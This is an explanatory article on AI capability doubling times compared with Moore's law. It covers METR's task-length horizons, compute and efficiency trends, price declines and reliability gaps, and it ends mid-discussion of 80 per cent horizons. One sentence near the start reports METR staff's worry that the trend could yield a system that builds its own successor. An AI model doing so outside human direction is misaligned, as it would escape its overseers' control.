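# Does AI capability double like Moore's law, and what would that mean for automated software development?

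## What it means for AI capability to double, and how Moore's law compares

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. Many people now claim that AI capability doubles too, and much faster. The loosest version of the claim is that it doubles every year. *A new Moore's Law for AI agents*, an AI Digest explainer last updated in March 2026, gives a doubling time of seven months, or four months for 2024 and 2025 alone. A blog post, *METR Time Horizons*, gives a doubling time of about 3.5 months, or roughly tenfold growth per year.

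The three faster versions all come from one chart. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI models, times skilled humans on computer tasks, mostly programming, and gives AI systems the same tasks. The time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that the systems complete successfully half the time, and it has been doubling. The Indian Express compared the chart with Moore's and reported that AI researchers and Wall Street investors study it closely. It also reported that METR's staff worry the trend could lead to a system that reliably completes very long programming tasks and might build its own successor.

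The AI models discussed here are mathematical functions with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Engineers first train a model on text. The model assigns probabilities to the next word, and a program compares them with the actual next word and adjusts the parameters slightly to make that word more likely. The program repeats this an enormous number of times. In reinforcement learning, which usually comes next, the model attempts tasks such as fixing a bug, a checker scores the attempts, and the program adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring behaviour more common. An AI agent is a model with access to tools, such as a command line or a browser, that carries out a task in many steps without a new prompt at each one. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers.

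### Doubling times and yearly factors

A quantity grows exponentially if it multiplies by the same factor in every equal stretch of time. If it doubles every *d* months, it grows by a factor of 2^(12/*d*) each year. That factor is 2 for a doubling time of twelve months and about 3.3 for seven months. In January 2026, METR estimated a doubling time of 89 days for models since 2024, which is 4.1 doublings a year, or a factor of about 17.

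| Doubling time | Growth in one year | Growth in five years |
|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 1.4× | 5.7× |
| 12 months | 2× | 32× |
| 7 months | 3.3× | 380× |
| 4 months | 8× | 33,000× |
| 89 days | 17× | 1.5 million× |

Arguments about AI forecasts tend to start with the right-hand column. Doubling times of seven months and 89 days both sound fast, but after five years the growth they produce differs by a factor of about 4,000. AI Digest has a small example of the problem. Its list of extrapolations puts eight-hour tasks in 2027, but according to the top of the same page, current agents can already do coding tasks of more than fourteen hours.

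On an ordinary chart, exponential growth looks almost flat for years and then rises off the top. Researchers therefore plot it on a logarithmic scale, where each equal step up the vertical axis multiplies the quantity by the same amount, usually ten. Exponential growth then appears as a straight line, and the steeper the line, the shorter the doubling time. These charts are easy to read, but they can make large errors look small. If the axis spans a factor of a million, a data point that is wrong by a factor of two is off by only a twentieth of the chart's height.

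### What Moore claimed, and what happened

Moore's law began as a claim about cost, which Gordon Moore, then director of research at Fairchild Semiconductor, made in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (Moore, 1965). Putting more components on a chip makes each one cheaper, until defects spoil so many chips that the cost per component rises again. At any given time, therefore, there is a number of components per chip that minimizes the cost of each. That number was about 50 in 1965 and had been doubling roughly every year. Moore saw no reason for the doubling to stop within ten years, which would bring the number to 65,000 by 1975.

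Moore had only five data points, covering 1959 to 1964, according to the Computer History Museum's page *1965*. In *Lithography and the Future of Moore's Law*, Moore (1995) recalled that the points fell close to a straight line on a logarithmic chart and that he extended the line. Starting from one transistor in 1959, sixteen annual doublings give 65,536 by 1975.

The forecast came roughly true, and in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, Moore (1975) broke the growth down by cause. Larger chips accounted for a factor of about 20 and finer lines for about 32. He attributed the remaining factor of about 100 to "circuit and device cleverness", meaning designs that wasted less of the chip's surface. He expected chips to keep growing and lines to keep shrinking, but the densest memory designs had so little waste left that he expected only one more factor of four from cleverness. He therefore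 revised his forecast to a doubling about every two years by the end of the decade.

Examining the factors behind a straight-line trend is still a good way to test whether it will continue. Moore had to look at each contributor to his curve to find that the biggest was about to run out, because the curve's shape up to 1975 didn't show this.

The two-year version of Moore's law is the one that lasted, partly because the industry adopted it. No law of physics kept it going. Intel describes it as an empirical observation that became a target for the company and its competitors, and the Computer History Museum calls it a self-fulfilling prophecy.

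The pace eventually slowed. Pat Gelsinger, then Intel's CEO, said at MIT that the doubling now took closer to three years, and that a modern factory cost about $20 billion, up from $10 billion seven or eight years earlier (Tom's Hardware, *Intel's CEO says Moore's Law is slowing to a three-year cadence*). Fortune (2024) judged the law no longer valid, strictly speaking. Hutcheson (2025), one of the law's champions for four decades, reached the same conclusion in *Moore's Law is dead. Long live Moore's Law*. His argument is economic, as Moore's was: the cost of a given area of silicon wafer is rising faster than the density of the components on it. In *Interconnects Beyond Copper, 1,000 CFETs, SK Hynix Next-Gen NAND, 2D Materials* (January 2026), Wong, Koch and Chiang write that improvements in scaling, power use and chip cost have "slowed to a crawl". Intel, which has an interest in the law's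 survival, maintains that new materials and advanced packaging keep it going.

Even in its good decades, Moore's law took more and more research to sustain. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, estimated that doubling chip density now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. In the working paper behind the article, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) added up research spending at 30 semiconductor firms and 11 equipment makers, then divided it by the wages of highly educated workers to get the number of researchers the money could have hired. That number rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014. They treated the growth rate of chip density as constant, so output per researcher must have fallen by the same factor, or 6.8 per cent a year. Counting the industry's spending more narrowly or more broadly gives an 8-fold or 26-fold fall.

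Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* commentary on the paper raised a fair objection to the word "harder". It pointed out that one doubling in the early 1970s took chips from 1 to 2 (in units of the density at the time), while a recent one took them from 32 million to 64 million. There is no obvious reason to expect those doublings to need the same number of people. Bloom and colleagues partly concede this. They count a fixed percentage improvement as one idea, call this "just a convenient definition", and remark that their title might more accurately have asked whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve.

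The growth in headcount still matters despite the objection. Chip density followed a straight line on the logarithmic chart because the industry kept hiring, which the line alone doesn't show. AI progress could also depend on growing effort, but unlike with Moore's law, that effort could grow without more hiring if AI systems take over part of the research.

### Why capability has no natural unit

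Transistors can be counted, and a count has a true zero and equal steps, so "twice as many" has only one meaning. Capability has neither. It is closer to the hardness of minerals on the Mohs scale, where talc gets 1 and gypsum gets 2 because gypsum scratches talc. Those numbers give the order of hardness, but they don't show that gypsum is twice as hard as talc.

Doubling a benchmark score doesn't necessarily mean doubling capability. If a model's score rises from 30 to 60 per cent, its score doubles, but its errors fall from 70 to 40 per cent, which is less than a halving. The gain might reflect a broad new skill or one trick that works on half the questions. From 60 per cent, the score can't double again, however much the model improves. A rise from 98 to 99 per cent looks small, but it halves the errors. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that frontier models, the most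 capable ones at a given date, gained 30 percentage points in a year on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions. A gain of that size would quadruple a score of 10 per cent but less than double a score of 40 per cent.

Combining many benchmarks into a single score per model doesn't remove the difficulty. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the field, does this statistically in its Epoch Capabilities Index. Its *Trends in AI* dashboard, updated on 5 November 2026, reports that training compute (the calculations that go into training a model) grows 5× a year, doubling every 5.2 months. For capability, it reports a rise of 14 index points a year and no doubling time. Epoch AI is right to leave one out, because a doubling is a ratio and the index has no meaningful zero. Adding 100 points to every model's score would change the ratios between models but not the gaps.

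Whether AI capability grows exponentially depends on the scale used to measure it. On a new index that doubles with every 10 points of the old index, the same models would show exponential growth, with a doubling time of under nine months. Taking the base-2 logarithm of METR's task lengths does the reverse, turning exponential growth into a linear rise of one unit every seven months. Nobody has a reason, independent of the trend, to prefer one scale.

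Doubling is better defined on METR's measure than on most, because minutes of human work are a real unit with a real zero. But a doubling of the time horizon describes only task length on METR's tasks, and doesn't establish that a two-hour task needs twice the ability of a one-hour task. AI Digest itself suspects that successive doublings are unequal, with more new skill needed to get from one week to two than from one year to two. Performance on test tasks can also differ from performance in ordinary work. Ramez Naam's November 2026 essay *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues that figures from inside AI companies show agents managing much shorter tasks in real research than the benchmark trend implies.

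O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) skip these steps when they write, in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, that extrapolation makes AI "roughly 5000 times more capable than GPT-4 by 2030" (GPT-4 was OpenAI's leading model of 2023). According to their supplement, they took METR's time horizons at 80 per cent success, divided them all by GPT-4's value, selected the ten models with "gpt" in the name, fitted a straight line to the logarithms, and extended it to the end of 2030. The 5,000-fold increase is therefore in the length of task a model can reliably complete. If GPT-4 could reliably do a job that takes a person one minute, the projected model could do one that takes 83 hours, or about two working weeks. That would be a very large change, but the calculation doesn't show that AI would be 5,000 times more capable.

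The article also projects that AI in 2030 will be 200 times as capable as GPT-5, OpenAI's 2025 model, which implies that GPT-5 was already 25 times as capable as GPT-4. But the article earlier cites a framework that grades models across ten cognitive domains, on which GPT-4 scored 27 per cent and GPT-5 scored 57. GPT-5's score is only about twice GPT-4's, and no model could score four times as high as GPT-4 because the maximum is 100 per cent. O'Neill and colleagues do caution that the trend may not carry over to real-world tasks.

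### The quantities that do double

"Capability" can refer to four kinds of quantity that can have a doubling or halving time: inputs, efficiency, price and measured performance. Epoch AI's figure for training compute measures one input. Another is the worldwide stock of AI chips, whose combined computing capacity has grown about 3.3× a year since 2022, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. For price, *La Ley de Moore se queda corta*, from the Spanish technology site Xataka, reports an Epoch AI study in which the cost of reaching a fixed level of performance fell 13-fold a year. O'Neill and colleagues' table of doubling times covers efficiency and measured performance.

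| Kind | Example | Doubling or halving time | Factor per year | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Training compute of frontier language models | 5.2 months | 5× | Epoch AI |
| Inputs | Computing capacity of all AI chips | 7 months | 3.3× | Emberson |
| Efficiency | Smallest model to score above 60% on MMLU, a broad knowledge test | 3.3 months (halving) | 12× | O'Neill and colleagues |
| Price | Cost of a fixed level of performance | 3.2 months (halving) | 13× | Xataka |
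| Measured performance | Task length at 80% success | 6.8 months | 3.4× | O'Neill and colleagues |

Some of these rates are more reliable than others. The efficiency figure is based on only five models, the same number of data points Moore had, and its uncertainty range is 2.5 to 5.1 months. The price study used five tests, and Xataka reports Epoch's warning that companies can tune models for particular tests without improving them as much on real tasks.

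The comparison also depends on which data series are chosen. O'Neill and colleagues started with 298 series, kept the 158 that fitted a growing exponential reasonably well, and chose 12 of those as evidence that AI outpaces Moore's law. A series that grew in a straight line, stalled or shrank was unlikely to be included. Even among those 12, three doubled more slowly than every two years: total private investment in AI, AI patents, and new industrial robots in China.

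## Growth in computing power, efficiency and price

AI's closest equivalents to Moore's transistor counts are inputs such as chips, dollars and megawatts, but measurements become less reliable the further they are from the hardware. Efficiency is harder to estimate than computing power, and a price trend depends on what counts as the same product from one year to the next.

### Training compute and the clusters behind it

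Researchers count training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications. The total for a training run is the number of chips multiplied by the peak speed of each chip, the length of the run, and the fraction of peak speed that the chips achieve in practice. Epoch AI's figure of 5× a year is at the top of the usual range. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) cites growth of 4–5× a year since 2010, and in one place 4.1×. Over five years, compute would grow about 1,200-fold at 4.1× a year and about 3,100-fold at 5×.

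Pilz and colleagues also measured clusters, the sets of chips on a single site that do most of this work. They collected data on about 500 clusters from 2019 to early 2025, using company announcements, supercomputer rankings and Epoch AI's records. They fitted trends to the 57 that were among the world's ten fastest when they started operating.

| Leading AI clusters, 2019–2025 | Factor per year | Doubling time |
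|---|---|---|
| Computing performance | 2.5× | 9 months |
| Number of chips | 1.6× | 18 months |
| Performance per chip | 1.6× | 18 months |
| Power needed | 2.0× | about a year |
| Hardware cost | 1.9× | about a year |
| Performance per watt | 1.34× | 28 months |

The 90 per cent interval for performance growth is narrow, at 2.4× to 2.7× a year, but it reflects only how closely these clusters follow the line. The dataset covers an estimated 10–20 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, and about half of the systems used for the 25 largest training runs. The starting year also matters. xAI's Colossus, the leading cluster in March 2025 with 200,000 chips, was just over 50 times as fast as Summit, the American government machine that led in 2019. That is growth of only about 1.9× a year. The fitted trend is steeper because it leaves out clusters built before 2019, several of which were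 well above the later trend. Pilz and colleagues had too little data on those clusters to include them.

Only part of this growth resembles Moore's law. Across AI chips, performance at 16-bit precision (a common number format for training) has improved by 1.38× a year, doubling every 26 months, which is close to Moore's revised forecast. Performance per chip grew faster in the leading clusters because their owners bought the newest chips, and they also bought 1.6 times as many each year.

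Most of the growth came from higher spending. If performance grew 2.5× a year while hardware cost grew 1.9×, a fixed budget bought only about 1.3× as much performance each year. At that rate, performance per dollar would take two and a half years to double.

Training compute has also grown faster than the clusters. Some of the difference must come from longer runs, better use of the chips, training across several sites, or lower-precision arithmetic, which lets a chip do more operations per second. Training shifted from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers over the period, and partly to 8-bit. These sources of growth run out fairly quickly. If a three-month run doubled in length every year, it would take two years after three doublings, and its hardware would be out of date before it finished.

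### Algorithmic efficiency and effective compute

Better training methods let a company reach the same performance with less compute. Algorithmic efficiency measures how much less. Researchers can't observe it directly, so they infer it from the performance of models trained with different amounts of compute.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) put models from different years on one scale in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, because most benchmarks become too easy within a few years. They gave each model a capability *C* and each benchmark a difficulty *D*, and assumed that scores follow an S-shaped curve. A model scores 50 per cent when *C* equals *D*, close to zero when the benchmark is much too hard, and close to 100 when it is much too easy. They then found the values that best fitted 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The Epoch Capabilities Index uses the same method with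 different units.

The next step relates capability to training compute *F*:

*C* = *k* log *F* + *b*

Here *k* is the capability gained from more compute, and *b* is the quality of the methods. To estimate *k*, Ho and colleagues used families of models that Meta had trained in several sizes with the same recipe, so that compute varied but the methods didn't. The average *k* was 0.168. Using this value, they calculated *b* for the frontier models and found that it rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

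The range around that estimate runs from 1× a year, which means no algorithmic progress, to 50×, which means the compute requirement halves every two months. Much of the uncertainty comes from *k*, because a small change in it has a large effect on an exponential. Only three model families had enough data, with four models in each. Llama 2 gives 4× a year and Llama 3.1 gives 20×, a difference Ho and colleagues couldn't explain. The sixfold figure is therefore a rough central guess.

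Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a reference date. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), Hernandez and Brown observed that gains from hardware and algorithms multiply, and argued for combining them. For example, if training compute grew 5× a year and algorithmic efficiency grew 3×, effective compute would grow 15× a year, doubling about every three months.

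The range of efficiency estimates changes that answer considerably:

| Efficiency gain per year | Growth in effective compute at 5× training compute | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 1× | 5× | 5.2 months |
| 3× | 15× | 3.1 months |
| 6× | 30× | 2.4 months |
| 50× | 250× | 1.5 months |

### What more compute buys

Fast growth in effective compute doesn't necessarily mean fast growth in performance. Scaling laws describe the relationship between the two. They concern the model's loss, which measures its error in predicting the next word. Over a wide range, loss follows a simple formula:

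loss = floor + *A* × (compute)^(−α)

The floor is the error that no amount of compute removes, because text is not fully predictable. The exponent α is small. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) measured 0.093 in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, and the other studies they cite found values from 0.092 to 0.154, depending partly on the data and on how the text was split into pieces.

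With an exponent of 0.093, doubling compute removes about 6 per cent of the error above the floor. Halving that error takes about 1,700 times as much compute, which is more than four and a half years of growth at 5× a year. With an exponent of 0.154, halving the error takes about 90 times as much compute, or a little under three years of growth.

A small fall in loss can make a model much more useful, so loss alone doesn't show how fast AI is improving. On Ho and colleagues' scale, capability rises by a fixed amount each time compute is multiplied by a fixed factor, so if compute grows exponentially, capability rises steadily over time. They also found that the logarithm of METR's time horizon rises roughly in line with capability. If both relationships hold, doubling the time horizon takes about three times as much effective compute.

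### How much of the progress is algorithmic

Multiplying compute by efficiency gives a sensible forecast only if efficiency would keep improving even if compute stopped growing. Gundlach and colleagues found reasons to doubt that it would, at least at the same rate.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), led by Ho, estimated that language models became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. A later study tried to explain this gain by replacing the components of a small modern model one at a time with older versions and measuring how much more compute it then needed to reach the same loss. Most changes improved efficiency by less than a factor of two. The gains also overlapped, so the measured combined gain was only 7.9×, rather than the 21.7× predicted by multiplying the separate results. Even with generous allowances for improvements the study didn't test, the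 total at small scale was below 100×.

The missing gains appeared in experiments that trained models of different sizes. The experiments compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the LSTM, an older design that processes text one piece at a time. As compute increases, the transformer's loss falls with a larger exponent. If the exponents are α for the transformer and β for the LSTM, the ratio of the LSTM's compute needs to the transformer's grows in proportion to (compute)^(α/β − 1). The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one.

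Gundlach and colleagues extended these curves to the compute budgets of 2023. At those budgets, replacing the LSTM with an early transformer gave a 352× gain, and a better balance between model size and training data gave 3.7×. Both changes matter more at larger scale. Everything else they included gave a combined 2.6×, for a total of about 3,360×. On a logarithmic scale, the two scale-dependent changes account for 88 per cent of the total.

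The 2024 paper credited the transformer with only about 20 per cent of the gains. It warned that this estimate could be too low if the transformer also made it easier to use more compute effectively, which is essentially what Gundlach and colleagues later found.

The experiments used models with at most 29 million parameters, and the 2023 figures come from extrapolating the curves far beyond that size, so a small error in the LSTM's exponent would change the total substantially. The work also stops at 2023, so it leaves out most of the recent gains from reinforcement learning. The basic result is more certain than the exact factors because the transformer's advantage was already growing within the tested range.

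The word "algorithmic" is also misleading, because measured efficiency can rise without any new algorithm. If a company trains a larger transformer every year without inventing anything, its models seem to become more efficient relative to an LSTM, because the transformer's advantage increases with scale, but not relative to the previous year's transformer. In an example from Gundlach and colleagues, the same sequence of models gains 63 per cent in efficiency a year against one reference design and nothing against another.

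Algorithmic progress could continue even if compute stopped growing. A new design as important as the transformer would still bring a large gain, perhaps an enormous one at today's scale. But these gains would come in occasional jumps, so a smooth yearly rate would no longer describe progress. Such a design could also be hard to recognise in small tests, which is one reason the compute available for experiments may limit automated research.

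*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) combines four estimates of efficiency growth into a single rate for a model of automated AI research. The estimates range from about 1.1× a year, for the gains that Gundlach and colleagues found to be independent of scale, to 3.2× a year, for reductions in the compute needed to run models. The combined rate is about 2.5× a year, with a range of 1.5× to 7.5×. It depends partly on judgement, since Tadepalli gave half the weight to the 3.2× estimate. The 1.1× estimate is best read as a lower bound because it excludes inventions like the transformer.

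### Prices per token and per task

AI companies charge by the token, a word or part of a word that the model reads or writes. The cost of a task is the price per token times the number of tokens used. Many recent models use more tokens because they generate long chains of reasoning before they answer, so a task can cost more even when the price per token falls. If the price per token falls by 40 per cent and the number of tokens doubles, the task costs 20 per cent more.

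*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) estimates how quickly the cost of achieving a fixed benchmark score fell. It calculates the cost of whole benchmark runs from Epoch AI's token counts and archived prices from April 2024 to November 2025, focusing on models that no earlier model had beaten on both price and performance. The cost fell by a factor of 5.3 a year on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and by 11.7 a year on competition mathematics. On SWE-bench Verified, where models fix real software bugs, the estimate was 4.7. That estimate came from only 13 data points, and its interval runs from a price rise to a 32-fold fall, so the evidence is too thin to establish a trend for software development.

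Over the same period, the cost of getting the best available score rose between 3× and 18× a year. Prices fall rapidly for users content with last year's performance but may rise for those who always need the best model, because beating the previous record can take much more computation. If a given amount of computation becomes ten times cheaper but a new record takes a hundred times as much, that record costs ten times more. On GPQA Diamond, holding the cost of the run constant roughly halved the rate of improvement.

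A broader measure of the market shows a much slower fall. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, studied 21,024 list prices from 86 providers, using a method that economists developed for products whose quality changes quickly, such as computers. It relates price to quality across all the models on sale and estimates how the price of a given quality changes over time. From January 2025 to July 2026, the price per token at constant quality fell about 40 per cent a year, halving roughly every 16 months. Half of the total change came in two months, when new models arrived, and prices didn't measurably fall in the first seven months of 2026.

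The two studies' results differ partly because they measure different things. Gundlach and colleagues tracked the models that offered the best value on particular tests, and their estimate for GPQA Diamond fell from 5.3× to 3.8× a year when they included every model. Zhu's index covers the whole range of models on sale over a later period and doesn't account for how many tokens each model uses.

Zhu also looked for a fall in the price per completed task and couldn't establish one. That isn't strong evidence against the 13-fold yearly fall that Epoch AI reported, because Zhu had token counts from only one date, in mid-2026, and applied them to all earlier months. The data also covered only 14 of the 87 models on Epoch AI's cost frontier.

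The 40 per cent figure also has a weakness, because it depends on how far apart models are on a capability scale, which Zhu could not measure with confidence. Six of the benchmarks that anchor the scale showed signs that their questions might have leaked into training data. Removing them barely changed the ranking of models, but it cut the estimated price decline by more than half under two of the three statistical treatments.

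### What could end the growth in inputs

Compute can't keep growing at this pace indefinitely, because its cost and power use are growing exponentially too. In March 2025, Colossus had about $7 billion of hardware and needed 300 megawatts, as much power as 250,000 households. If the trends in the leading clusters continued, the largest one at the end of 2026 would cost about $21 billion and need about 0.9 gigawatts. Pilz and colleagues extended the same trends to June 2030 and projected that the leading cluster would have two million chips, cost $200 billion and need 9 gigawatts.

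They thought the industry could probably supply the chips and the money, given how fast chip production had grown and the scale of commitments such as Stargate, a $500 billion data-centre project. They expected power to be the main constraint. Nine gigawatts is the output of about nine nuclear reactors, more than any existing industrial site uses. Companies could spread a training run over several sites to avoid drawing that much power at one, but they would still need the same total.

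Money could still become the constraint earlier, since a $200 billion cluster makes sense only if investors expect AI revenue to grow on a similar scale. The best models are also getting more expensive to run, which raises total spending, partly because each attempt in reinforcement learning costs more.

If hardware budgets stopped growing and performance per dollar followed its historical trend, the performance of the leading clusters would grow by about 1.3× a year instead of 2.5×. Growth in effective compute could slow by more than that. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al.) argues that limits on compute may also slow algorithmic progress, because many of the measured gains appeared only as models got larger. A forecast that assumes slower growth in compute but keeps algorithmic efficiency improving at 3× a year could therefore be too optimistic.

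## Measuring capability by the length of tasks AI completes

Growth in compute and efficiency matters for software development only if the resulting models can do more of the work. The best-known measure of this is METR's time horizon, which is how long humans take to do the tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced it to compare models from 2019 and 2025 on the same scale.

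An agent's two-hour horizon describes how hard a task it can complete, though people often misread it as how long the agent can work on its own. The agent usually finishes such a task several times faster than a person would. The parts of a long task must also depend on one another, as when debugging a complex system in which each fix exposes a new fault. A thousand one-hour maths problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times, according to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR's page for new measurements.

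### From timed tasks to a single number

The original suite had 170 tasks. Kwa and colleagues wrote 66 of them for the suite. Each of these is a single step that takes a person one to 30 seconds, such as picking the shell script out of four file names. Without them, the oldest models would have failed almost everything. Another 97 tasks came mostly from HCAST, a collection of software tasks that take between one minute and 30 hours. The last seven were the machine-learning engineering problems from RE-Bench, which take eight hours each.

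In the middle of the range, fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes. Working out conversion rules from example files and writing a script to apply them takes 56 minutes. Making a trading-strategy testing tool 30 times faster takes a working day. A program scores all the tasks.

To time the tasks, METR hired professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity who averaged about five years' experience. They made more than 800 attempts, which took 2,529 hours in total. According to a review of *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, they earned extra for speed or success, and an attempt failed if they gave up, submitted a wrong answer or reached the eight-hour limit.

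The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times people took in successful attempts. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. Nearly half of the 558 attempts on the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks failed. Excluding them probably makes some hard tasks look shorter than they are, because the average leaves out the slowest people. METR had no human times for 21 of the HCAST tasks, so it used its researchers' estimates.

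The agents then attempt the same tasks. Each agent combines a model with a scaffold, the program that gives the model its tools and feeds the results back to it. Kwa and colleagues ran each agent about eight times on each task (METR now runs each six times) and recorded every run as a success or a failure. On tasks scored on a continuous scale, a run counted as a success if its score reached a threshold that represented human performance.

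Agents succeed less often as tasks get longer, but the decline is gradual. METR summarizes it with a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that relates the probability of success to the logarithm of human time:

*p* = σ(β(log *h* − log *t*)), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*))

Here *p* is the probability of success, *t* is the task's length, *h* is the agent's 50 per cent horizon and β is the steepness of the curve. With natural logarithms, the odds of success are (*h*/*t*)^β, which are even when *t* equals *h*.

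Suppose an agent completes 80 per cent of ten-minute tasks and 20 per cent of 160-minute tasks. Its odds of success are 4 to 1 at ten minutes and 1 to 4 at 160 minutes. The horizon, where the odds are even, is halfway between the two lengths on a logarithmic scale, at 40 minutes, which is four times ten and a quarter of 160. β is 1, because making a task four times as long divides the odds by four. Real results don't sit exactly on a curve, so a program finds the values of *h* and β that best fit all the runs.

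METR estimates the uncertainty with a bootstrap. It draws a random selection of task families from the suite, allowing repeats, then random tasks within each family and random runs of each task, and fits the curve again. It does this 10,000 times, and the middle 95 per cent of the results form the interval. The interval shows how much the horizon depends on the tasks and runs METR happened to have. It doesn't cover errors in the human times, or how much better or worse agents might do at other types of work.

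Finally, Kwa and colleagues plotted the logarithm of each model's horizon against its release date and fitted a straight line. The horizon doubled every 207 days, with an interval of 166 to 240 days. They have more confidence in the slope than in any single point, because unusually easy tasks in the suite would overstate every model's horizon but barely change the slope.

### The series so far and its doubling times

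In January, METR (2026) moved to a larger suite called Time Horizon 1.1. It has 228 tasks, including 31 long ones, up from 14 in the old suite. METR also removed some flawed tasks and re-estimated 14 models. The new tasks changed the results noticeably. For example, the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5 rose from 2 hours and 17 minutes on the old suite to 3 hours and 34 minutes on the new one.

*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists most of the main steps in the series since ChatGPT, and Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* covers two of the later ones.

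| Model | Released | 50% horizon | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds | Kwa and colleagues |
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds | Lee |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | METR |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes | Lee |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours | Lee |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 5.9 hours | Metavert |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | Lee |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | 2026 | at least 16 hours | Metavert |

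The last two models come from Anthropic and the others from OpenAI. From GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.6, the horizon grew about 200-fold in 35 months, which is one doubling every four and a half months. METR's fitted lines give different answers depending on which models they include:

| Models released since | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 3.6× |
| 2023 | 131 days | 6.9× |
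| 2024 | 89 days | 17× |

A later starting point gives a steeper line but leaves fewer models to fit. The line covering the longest period also combines results from two task suites. It uses old values for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, because METR didn't run models from before 2023 on the new suite, and new values for later models. The doubling time is 196 days, the same as on the old suite, although the points follow the line slightly less closely.

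*METR Time Horizons* reports that METR suspected from the start that growth had sped up in 2024, but had only six data points to go on. The blog post accepts the faster rate and predicts that it will fall back in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of compute spending. A company can multiply its spending on reinforcement learning quickly only while that spending is a small part of its budget.

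METR revised the series again on 3 March 2026 to correct a mistake in its regularization, a penalty that stops a fit from settling on extreme values. The penalty can flatten the fitted curve, and if a model passes most of the suite, a flatter curve reaches 50 per cent at a longer task. The correction cut recent models' horizons by up to 20 per cent, with Opus 4.6's falling from about 14.5 hours to 12.

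METR calculated the 89-day doubling time before this correction, which should change it only slightly. Two years at that rate contain about eight doublings. Cutting the final value by 20 per cent removes a third of one doubling, which adds about four days to the doubling time.

The uncertainty in each measurement is a much bigger problem. METR's interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, so the model could be anywhere from no better than GPT-5.2 to more than ten times better. Lee reports that METR's David Rein has stressed that the noise is extreme. Lee concludes that nobody can tell whether the apparent acceleration in early 2026 was real.

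Researchers also disagree about whether a straight line is the right shape. For example, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that going from three-minute to 30-minute tasks is much easier for AI than going from 30-minute to five-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

### Why the 80 per cent horizon is so much shorter

In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objects to the chart mainly because it is based on a 50% success rate, and an employee who failed at half of all assignments would soon lose their job. He thinks reliability has always been the central weakness of generative AI.

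METR also publishes an 80 per cent horizon, the task length at which the same curve gives an 80 per cent chance of success. Kwa and colleagues found that it was four to six times shorter than the 50 per cent horizon but doubled at nearly the same pace, every 204 days. The gap between the two horizons depends on the steepness of the curve, β. An 80 per cent chance of success means odds of 4 to 1, so the 50 per cent horizon is 4^(1/β) times as long as the 80 per cent one, which is 4 times as long if β is 1 and 16 times if β is 0.5.

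The philosopher Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple model that predicts a smaller gap. Suppose that for every minute of human work a task contains, an agent has the same small chance of making a fatal mistake. Its chance of success then decays like a radioactive material:

*p* = 2^(−*t*/*h*)

An agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks would complete a quarter of two-hour tasks and an eighth of three-hour tasks. Its 80 per cent horizon would be 0.32 times its 50 per cent horizon, and its 99 per cent horizon would be about one-seventieth of its 50 per cent horizon.

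METR's figures for four 2025 models, all from the original task suite, allow a quick test. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) gives the values for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and *tdko's Shortform*, by a forum user, gives those for GPT-5 and its predecessor o3. METR put Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at four hours and 49 minutes for 50 per cent success and 27 minutes for 80 per cent.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon predicted by Ord's model | 80% horizon from METR |
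|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55 min | 18 min | 20 min |
| o3 | 92 min | 30 min | 20 min |
| GPT-5 | 137 min | 44 min | 25 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 min | 93 min | 27 min |

Ord's model fits Claude 3.7 Sonnet well but fits each later model less well. For Opus 4.5, it predicts an 80 per cent horizon more than three times too long. The 50 per cent horizon is actually nearly eleven times the 80 per cent horizon, which corresponds to a β of about 0.6.

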